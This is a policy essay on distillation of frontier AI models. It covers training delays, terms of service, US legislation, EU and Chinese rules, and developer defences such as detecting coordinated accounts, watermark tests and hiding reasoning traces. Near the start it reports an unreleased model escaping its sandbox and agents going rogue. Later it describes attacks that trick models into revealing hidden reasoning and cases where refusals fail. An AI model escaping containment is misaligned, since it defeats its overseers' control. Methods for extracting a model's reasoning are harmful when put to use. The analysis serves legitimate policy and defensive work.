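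OpenAI also slowed down, and press reports again connect the slowdown with the behaviour of the models themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) covered another announcement of a training pause, as reports of AI agents going rogue mounted.

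If copying strongly discouraged caution, one would expect developers to become less cautious as copying grew. Anthropic's February decision fits that pattern, but the decisions from August onwards do not. However, the summer's incidents and worries about AI speeding up its own development could easily have outweighed any effect of copying. The record shows that copying doesn't make unilateral caution impossible, but it can't show whether developers would have waited longer without copying.

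### How much the delay bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models and use the improvements when training starts.

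The same reasoning suggests that a six-week delay shortens the company's lead by less than six weeks. A product based on the new model may arrive six weeks late, but the company's research falls behind by much less. The decision to delay is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice a lead than the six-week figure suggests. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead many times. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

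A different measure in the same announcement could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects the following delays if developers kept to such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

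| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of how AI progress might accelerate to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The estimated delay was 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 days for the 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures come from that single model of AI progress, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer wait is high.

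A waiting period does more than a postponed training run because it applies to every new model, but a copier can undermine it more easily. If a developer sold access to a new model while still barring its own researchers from using it, a rival could use the model's answers in the work the developer had postponed. To prevent this, a developer that waits alone would have to keep the model off the market for the same period and lose the sales.

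## What terms of service and governments can do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use their terms of service to forbid customers from copying their models. This costs them almost nothing, whereas keeping a model off the market would lose them sales. Enforcing the terms against a company in Shanghai or Hangzhou is much harder than writing them, so American developers have also restricted who may open an account and asked the US government for help.

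### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for business customers, as it stood in June 2025, bars them from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". As exceptions, OpenAI has allowed customers to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they keep those models to themselves, and to fine-tune the models OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks".

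A January 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbids customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models, and from reselling the service. An earlier version did not ban reselling. The addition matters because proxy services that resell access carried some of the traffic described in Anthropic's reports.

In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* barred users from developing any machine learning models with its services. A year later, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred only the development of models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio. By April 2025, Google had also forbidden customers to extract or replicate any component of the service, including the underlying data. The ban on competing models was still in the terms in May 2026, according to the *Gemini API Terms of Service* page on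 the tracking site ConductAtlas.

The reach of these clauses depends on the word "compete". GPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, so almost any language model competes with them in some use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a Microsoft clause that avoids the question of competition by barring the use of Copilot's data to improve any other AI service.

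The licences of open-weight models vary more, and several have become more permissive:

| Model and year | Rule on training other models with its outputs |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Only to improve Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Allowed, but the name of the new model must begin with "Llama" |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (Stability AI, 2024) | Not to create or improve other foundational generative models |
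| Aya Expanse (Cohere, 2024) | Not for commercial purposes |
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | Allowed, but a model distilled from Gemma to perform similarly inherits Google's limits on use |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Allowed; DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Allowed |

Meta's naming rule gives some idea of how closely developers follow these licences. The rule requires "Llama" at the start of the model's name, but DeepSeek called one of the models it distilled from R1 "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B".

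Google's original Gemma licence is unusual because it requires anyone who distils Gemma into a similar model to pass Google's list of prohibited uses on to the people who receive the new model. This restricts how people may use the new model, but does not require the distiller to train it to refuse anything.

### Suing a copier

In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had enforced such terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Neither Just Security nor Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, mentions a developer suing an alleged distiller since then. The lawsuits Johnson mentions were brought against American AI companies by media organisations, artists and others whose work went into the training data.

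Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since these companies are among the richest in the world. Henderson and Lemley think the legal claims are doubtful.

If a customer promised not to train a competing model and then trained one, breach of contract seems the natural claim. The main obstacle is the doctrine of copyright pre-emption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. If nobody owns the copyright in Claude's answers, a term that forbids customers to copy them for training may look like a private attempt to create that copyright.

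American courts disagree about how far a company's contract can restrict the use of material in which the company holds no copyright. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a database of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, which collected and sold posts from X, largely because X was claiming control that copyright law had not given it. A developer's chance of enforcing its terms could therefore depend on where it sues.

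Henderson and Lemley add that antitrust law and other public-policy doctrines may invalidate clauses that restrict competition. They expect such clauses to fare worse in court than "responsible use" clauses, which ban things like disinformation. A ban on copying Claude may therefore be harder to enforce than a ban on misusing it.

Even a developer that won would have to prove its losses. The distiller has usually paid for its tokens, so the developer's loss is the sales it lost to the distiller's model because of the copying. To calculate that loss, a court would need to know how much of the model's capability came from distillation, which nobody outside the distiller's company can currently estimate well.

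Copyright gives developers little protection against distillation. American law requires a human author, and a model's answer to a prompt generally has none. Several developers also disclaim ownership of the output or assign it to the user. The model's weights might not qualify for copyright either, because a court could treat them as purely functional. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks only on copyrighted works, so it is also of limited use.

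A developer that proved it owned the copyright in its model's outputs would still face the defence of fair use, which Anthropic successfully invoked for its own training on books. A federal judge rejected that defence in February 2025 in a case against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing research tool, but human editors, not a model, had written that material.

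Trade secret law fits some of the alleged conduct better. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. An ordinary answer that Anthropic sells to a customer does not qualify, but the hidden reasoning that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly tricked Claude into revealing might, because Anthropic withholds it.

The claim then depends on how the rival got the secret. The federal statute permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper means. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a legal paper on AI tools that take software apart, concludes that trade secret law does little to restrict them unless the reverse engineering involves some other legal violation. By that reasoning, a customer that uses its real name to study Claude's answers is probably safe from a trade secret claim, but using false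 identities would increase its risk.

In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta considered a case in which a competitor had used a program to take millions of insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote for free, but the court held that taking so many could still count as misappropriating the database behind them. A developer could cite this precedent to argue by analogy that 151 million exchanges reveal something that no single answer does.

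The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who breaches the terms of service by training a model therefore probably does not break it either. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is in a weaker position, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a company broke the law when it kept using Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address.

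Henderson and Lemley doubt that this statute will help developers much. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, expresses similar doubts about computer-access and trade secret law as tools against coordinated, industrial-scale copying tied to a state.

Ordinary fraud law avoids most of these problems. A prosecutor who charges someone with using stolen payment cards doesn't need to prove who owns Claude's answers. But the suspects are mostly in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

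### Foreign defendants and resold data

A developer that sued Moonshot or Alibaba would have to prove who was behind the accounts, probably by disclosing detection methods it prefers to keep secret. If it won, it would have to rely on any assets or sales the defendant had outside China to collect damages, because no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments.

Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera is a fair guide to what lawsuits can achieve. In 2020 an American jury awarded Motorola about $765 million for stolen trade secrets and copied software. Courts later reduced the award, and the companies were still litigating the case four years after the verdict. Hytera sold physical radios, which an American court could order off the market. A court can order a company to stop distributing an open-weight model, but it can't recall copies that people have already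 downloaded.

Terms of service are even harder to enforce against people who buy resold answers. Henderson and Lemley explain that the terms bind only people who deal with the developer, not everyone who obtains the output. If a user posts Claude's answers online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to any terms.

SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses of buying Claude transcripts from data vendors, could make this argument. Anthropic would have a contract claim against the person who used Claude, if it could find that person, and possibly against the vendor. Trade secret law also covers a buyer who knew or should have known that someone obtained the material improperly, but most transcripts of people using Claude for ordinary work contain no Anthropic trade secrets.

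### Refusing the account

Developers can refuse service without going to court. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and Google limits the Gemini API to a list of regions. A location-based block does little to stop a Chinese company that opens an account through a subsidiary in Singapore.

In September 2025 Anthropic tried to close this gap by restricting access based on ownership as well as location. It barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region where Anthropic does not sell. Its main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state and that subsidiaries could use Claude to develop their own models through distillation.

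The rule was clear, but it mainly affects companies that are open about who owns them. The largest campaigns Anthropic has counted came after it, in the summer of 2026. MiniMax allegedly hid behind a shell company, and Alibaba replaced its banned accounts. The rule also shuts out Chinese-owned businesses that never meant to copy anything and would have used Claude for tasks like answering customers' emails.

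An access ban can still support a legal claim. A banned rival has no permission to use the model and has to lie to get access, whereas without the ban it might have been an ordinary customer breaching its terms.

### What Washington has done

The American government has announced or considered many measures in 2026, but most of them impose no obligation on any company:

| Measure | Status | Effect |
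|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4, April | In force as policy | Commits agencies to share information and explore penalties |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June | In force | Tells security agencies to form partnerships with willing developers |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July; no Entity List action by mid-October | Could cut companies off from American goods or finance |
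| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Proposed; approved in committee in April | Public list of copiers, optional sanctions |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Proposed in October | No Chinese models in the federal government |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | No listed Chinese models, or derivatives of them, in the Department of Defense |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October | Voluntary standards against distillation attacks |
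| Chip rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

In the April memo, Michael Kratsios committed the government to telling American developers which actors and tactics it had seen, helping companies coordinate, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The memo announced no sanctions. The day after its release, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security.

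Antitrust law has been a practical obstacle to coordination. American developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but they are unsure how much they may legally tell one another about suspicious accounts. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of this kind would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government says they are legal. The government could follow the precedent of 2014, when the antitrust agencies declared that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally acceptable. Congress turned this into law the following year.

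The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy 120 days to develop partnerships that protect leading AI technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships are voluntary for companies and could involve shared intelligence, joint testing and help with vetting staff.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, after the release of Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the government already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against industrial-scale fraud. By 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* by the newsletter writer Zhou (2026). American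 exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on that list.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not do much to stop distillation. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, because the Commerce Department believed it was helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still accuses it of distilling Claude in 2026. The list restricts exports, and the department has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it. Blocking sanctions, which freeze property and forbid transactions, would go much further.

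### What would count as an attack

The most important of the bills is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by the Republican Bill Huizenga. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

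The bill as introduced would give the Secretary of State 180 days to identify foreign companies that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The State Department would publish a list of them. The President could then freeze their property, but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion an advantage, because a threat that the President can withdraw gives a company a reason to stop.

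To count as an attack, the extraction must be unauthorised, serve to train or improve another model, and meet at least one of three conditions:

- The querying gets around technical, contractual or geographic controls.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms of service that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular skills, coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same kinds of evidence in its February report.

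The last condition would give private terms of service force that they may lack in court. A foreign company could end up on a government list for breaking a clause that no judge would enforce. A developer could also change what counts as an attack by changing its terms.

The bill's definition covers some of the disputed cases much better than others. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's alleged use of fraudulent accounts clearly fits. Moonshot's alleged use of gpt-oss-20b does not, because the bill protects only closed models. The bill targets foreign companies, so it wouldn't apply to xAI's partial distillation of OpenAI's models either. SenseTime is a borderline case because the definition concerns querying, and SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's queries.

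The bill also required a committee of officials to decide within 210 days whether to put the copiers on the Entity List. Read literally, this deadline covers only companies identified after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns Anthropic has already described might not trigger it, although the optional sanctions would cover them.

The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, backed by Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary exchange among open models. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the cost.

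Two other proposals would restrict the use of finished models instead of the copying. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would order the Department of Defense to exclude models from ten Chinese developers. Zhou explains that it would also exclude derivatives of those models, including models substantially derived from them by distillation. Nvidia, an American company whose Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese ones, could therefore lose military customers.

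### The November rule on chips

Of these measures, only the one on chips restricts what the accused companies can do now. Before November 2026, the United States required licences to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an explanation by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), the Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

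The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt. The rule took effect immediately, but the government is taking comments for 60 days and could revise it.

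The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

A rough calculation shows which kinds of training this affects. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens of copied text takes

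$$6 \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \times (4\times10^{9}) \approx 7.7\times10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s can fine-tune a model on copied answers in about 45 minutes. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take them nearly four months, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would take far longer. A rule that limits access to chips therefore hinders pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning much more than fine-tuning on copied answers. It could even make distillation more attractive, because a company short of chips has more reason to train on the outputs of someone else's model.

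Restricting access to overseas computing may reduce the total capability of Chinese models more than any measure against distillation would, given the delays Moonshot expects if it loses that access. But those delays would come from having less computing power, so they would affect a company that had never copied another developer's model just as much.

### Who else would pay

Some of these measures would affect researchers first. If a European university repeated Stanford's $500 Alpaca experiment today with a closed American model and broke the developer's terms, it could meet the House bill's definition of an attack. Although the bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. The State Department seems very unlikely to list a university over such a small experiment, but a cautious university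 lawyer might still advise against it.

The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale copying but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Henderson and Lemley object to the terms of service themselves, which they think discourage good-faith research, restrain competition and give developers something close to a copyright in material they do not own. Even a rule that nobody enforces can discourage careful people, because they are the only ones who obey it.

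Small companies also object to bans on distillation. Fedasiuk argues that a ban is unenforceable, since any customer can turn saved answers into training data, and that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else. Sanctions on laboratories that distil models would also affect American companies that never dealt with them directly. Just Security expects cloud providers to face new screening duties, and businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models to face hard questions, even though the licences allowed it.

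The more serious objection for safety is that none of these measures requires a copied model to be safe. The terms of service, the legal claims and the House bill all concern how a company got its training data. If Moonshot bought a licence from Anthropic to train on Claude's answers, then released the resulting model with no refusals, it would violate neither the terms nor the House bill. The same is true of a company that built an equally dangerous model without copying anyone.

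Supporters can reply that less copying means fewer dangerous models, whatever their safeguards. Whitesides told CyberScoop that each month of delay is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". His argument holds only if developers use that time to build safeguards.

### Duties on whoever releases the model

Governments could instead put safety duties on the company that releases a model, however it trained the model. The company would have to test for dangerous abilities, show that its safeguards withstand attacks, and report serious incidents. The same duties would apply to Anthropic, to Moonshot and to a start-up that paid for every token it distilled. Henderson and Lemley also favour legislation over private terms, but they want laws that separate good uses of AI from bad ones, which puts more of the responsibility on users.

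The European Union has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on any company that puts a new one on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork but not from the systemic-risk duties. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

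The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. This is a poor measure for distilled models because distillation aims to get more capability from less computation. The 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would use about $2.9\times10^{24}$ operations for pretraining, which is below the threshold, and fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens of Claude's reasoning would add less than 0.1%. The Act's preamble also counts computation spent on generating synthetic data, but generating a few billion tokens takes little computation. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, but it must first know about the model.

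If the Act's strictest duties apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot must assess and reduce the risk that the model's refusals fail under attack, as they did in FAR.AI's tests. But the Act doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

New York's legislature covered copied models more directly. The RAISE Act, an AI safety bill it passed in June 2025, applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This wording would have exempted almost all academic distillation and still covered a company like Moonshot. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of a California law, so the original wording is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current duties.

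China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, but they mainly cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules prohibit content that threatens state power or national unity, as well as discrimination and violence. They also require providers to use training data from lawful sources, which might give Chinese regulators a basis for acting against companies that collected data through fraud.

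A company that publishes its model's weights but offers no service in mainland China largely falls outside these rules. Similarly, DeepSeek's risk control system for R1 covers only the online service. Extending the Chinese rules to the release of weights would do more for safety abroad than any American list of copiers, because Chinese regulators have real power over the companies concerned. It would also require Beijing to care as much about foreign victims of cyberattacks as about political content at home.

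For open-weight models, legal duties to add safeguards before release have the same weakness as safety training, because users can remove the refusals afterward. To prevent this, a regulator would have to either require safeguards that survive further training, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably, or ban the release of weights for models above some level of dangerous capability. Such a ban would end much of the open research that critics of distillation rules want to protect.

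Laws are no easier to enforce abroad than terms of service. A European fine has little effect on a company with no European revenue, and anyone can upload model weights anonymously. Regulators have more power over the companies that host models or sell products built on them. Those companies could demand safety tests before offering a model, but they would also bear much of the cost of American sanctions.

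## What developers can detect and prevent

A company that sells access to a model receives every prompt its customers send, so it can look for copying without help from a court or a foreign regulator. It can also mark the model's text so that training on it leaves a trace, hide the reasoning that distillers want most, or withhold the model from the public. All of these defences burden honest customers, some much more than others.

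### Patterns across accounts

A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless. The sample prompt in Anthropic's February report asks for careful data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which many paying customers also want. According to Anthropic, a campaign becomes recognizable when tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all targeting the same narrow ability, arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company has built classifiers that look for these patterns, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and separate tools that find accounts acting together.

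The volume from any one account reveals much less. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more, so the company can detect the campaign only by linking the accounts.

Acting on those links can also affect bystanders. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers presumably lose their access when Anthropic closes the network, even if they didn't know about the distillation.

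Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. Genuine students, researchers and founders now have to prove more about themselves, which is hard for new companies with little paperwork. The checks have not ended the fraud, as the later Alibaba campaign alone involved about as many fraudulent accounts as the three campaigns in the February report combined.

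Each company also sees only its own traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies spread their operations across several providers to avoid detection at any single point. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum already had a general agreement for exchanging safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks and is open only to member firms.

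When companies share information about distillation campaigns, one company's discovery can protect the others, though antitrust law limits what they can share. But if one company wrongly flags an honest customer, several others might block that customer too, without explaining why. There are no public figures on how many campaigns companies have caught through sharing.

Developers can recognise a distillation campaign more easily than they can prove who ran it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July. The company blamed parts of the operation on people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard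 evidence for this. A company can close suspicious accounts without knowing who owns them, but a government has to identify those responsible before it can sanction them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because detection must be backed by credible enforcement.

### When a model gives another company's name

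The finished model can also provide evidence. When users ask a new model who made it, it sometimes names a rival's assistant, but this is weak evidence of distillation. A base model learns from the web which names tend to follow a phrase like "I am an AI assistant made by", and the web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, as DeepSeek found in its own training data. Another innocent explanation is that people whom developers pay to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT to do the work, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

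In a hypothetical example, 60% of distilled models sometimes get their own name wrong, as do 30% of models that learned only from the web. A wrong name would double the odds that a model is distilled, so someone who was 50% sure would become 67% sure, which is far from proof. A correct name is even weaker evidence, because developers normally train a model to give its own name.

### How a watermark reaches a student

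A statistical watermark can provide much stronger evidence. A language model often has several equally acceptable next tokens, and a watermark leaves a pattern in which ones are chosen. In the scheme that Sander and colleagues mainly tested, software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to select a "green list", a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and makes the tokens on it slightly more probable. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

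Sander and colleagues found that a student trained on this text picks up a slight preference for the same green tokens after the same preceding tokens. They call such text radioactive, because it contaminates whatever trains on it. To test a suspect model, the teacher's owner scores $N$ of its tokens and counts the green ones, $S$. If the model never trained on the watermarked text, $S$ follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a count at least this high is

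$$p = \sum_{s=S}^{N} \binom{N}{s}\gamma^s(1-\gamma)^{N-s}$$

In one of their tests, $\gamma$ was 0.25 and $N$ was 225,000. An innocent model should choose about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 205. If a suspect chose 57,150, its share would be 25.4% instead of 25%, a difference no reader could notice. But an innocent model would reach that count less than once in 100,000 tests.

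The formula holds only if the tokens are independent, so the test counts each combination of tokens once. It also skips combinations whose opening tokens appear in the watermarked prompt, since any model may continue a pattern in its prompt. When Sander and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on watermarked text, using only the models' output text, the average $p$ was below $10^{-30}$ without these rules and 0.42 with them, close to the expected 0.5. The watermark must also suit the test. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) shows that with a scheme called WaterMax, the test can flag a model that was not trained on the teacher's watermarked text because it writes like the teacher.

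Sander and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's early Llama models on about 100,000 questions and answers from a later one, and varied the share that carried the watermark to see how much copied text the test needs.

| What the teacher's owner has | Share of training data with the watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and a record of the copied answers | 1% | $p$ below $10^{-30}$ |
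| The student's text and a record of the copied answers | 1% | $p$ below $10^{-10}$ |
| The student's weights only | 5% | $p$ below $10^{-5}$ |
| The student's text only | 10% | $p$ of about $10^{-5}$ or lower |

Most of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so an American developer could often use the more sensitive versions of the test. But the developer would rarely have a full record of the copied answers, because it doesn't know which accounts belonged to the copier.

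### Newer tests and Claude's watermark

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) improved the test for cases where the owner has only the suspect's text. They pass this text through a small, fixed model and compute the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. They do the same with fresh text from the teacher, written once with its real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys it has never used in public. After removing the directions that unrelated models share, they rank the keys by how closely each one's direction matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, $p$ is 0.001.

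The method was tested on 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older text-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The new method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark. It also has to examine student models on the subject they copied. In a test of 100 student models with a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged all of them on the kind of mathematics they had copied, but only 5% on code and 1% on general chat. The largest student model had 8.2 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many.

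When a teacher model only grades a student's work, the student has no text from the teacher to train on, so *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark into the scores. The student then picks up a detectable pattern in the form of its answers and the way it solves problems. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) have the teacher favour tokens that would leave the most detectable trace in a stand-in student trained on them. This strengthened detection with little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code.

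Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between suitable words. Honest customers lose almost nothing, because the company saw no effect on quality in its own tests and the mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

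The watermark is weak in code and factual statements, which leave few free choices of wording, and much of the alleged copying concerned code. Anthropic also cannot use it to confirm the accusations in its September report, because those campaigns ran no later than July, before the watermark existed. In future cases, a positive test would show that a model had learned from Claude's text, but Anthropic would still have to show how the developer got that text, since people will post watermarked text on the web and other developers will train on it by accident.

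### Hidden reasoning

Withholding the reasoning trace, or showing only a summary, reduces what a student model can learn from another model's answers. It also gives distillers a reason to trick the model into revealing the full trace. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their defences against this in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this in reasoning tokens, so the figure doesn't show how much finished code or how many grades distillers still collect. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

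Even a 99% reduction in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. However, many exchanges never become training examples, and a distiller can't choose which ones get through.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is a large improvement, but future attacks may differ from the ones OpenAI tested. The best outside sign that such defences work is the report that Z.AI delayed its next flagship model partly because of them.

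Safeguards against distillation can block legitimate requests by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers, and adds that the company may charge customers for legitimate requests it blocks, even if they get no answer.

A false positive rate of 0.1% can still block many legitimate requests because most requests are honest. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from distillers and up to 999 from honest customers, so more than half of the blocked requests could be legitimate. Developers can better distinguish distillers from honest customers by looking at whole accounts. If errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 100 requests would have about one chance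 in 6,500 of triggering three or more blocks, while a distiller who sent 100 would trigger about 90. But errors are unlikely to be independent, since a teacher who always asks Claude to explain every step may be blocked repeatedly.

### Traces that teach badly

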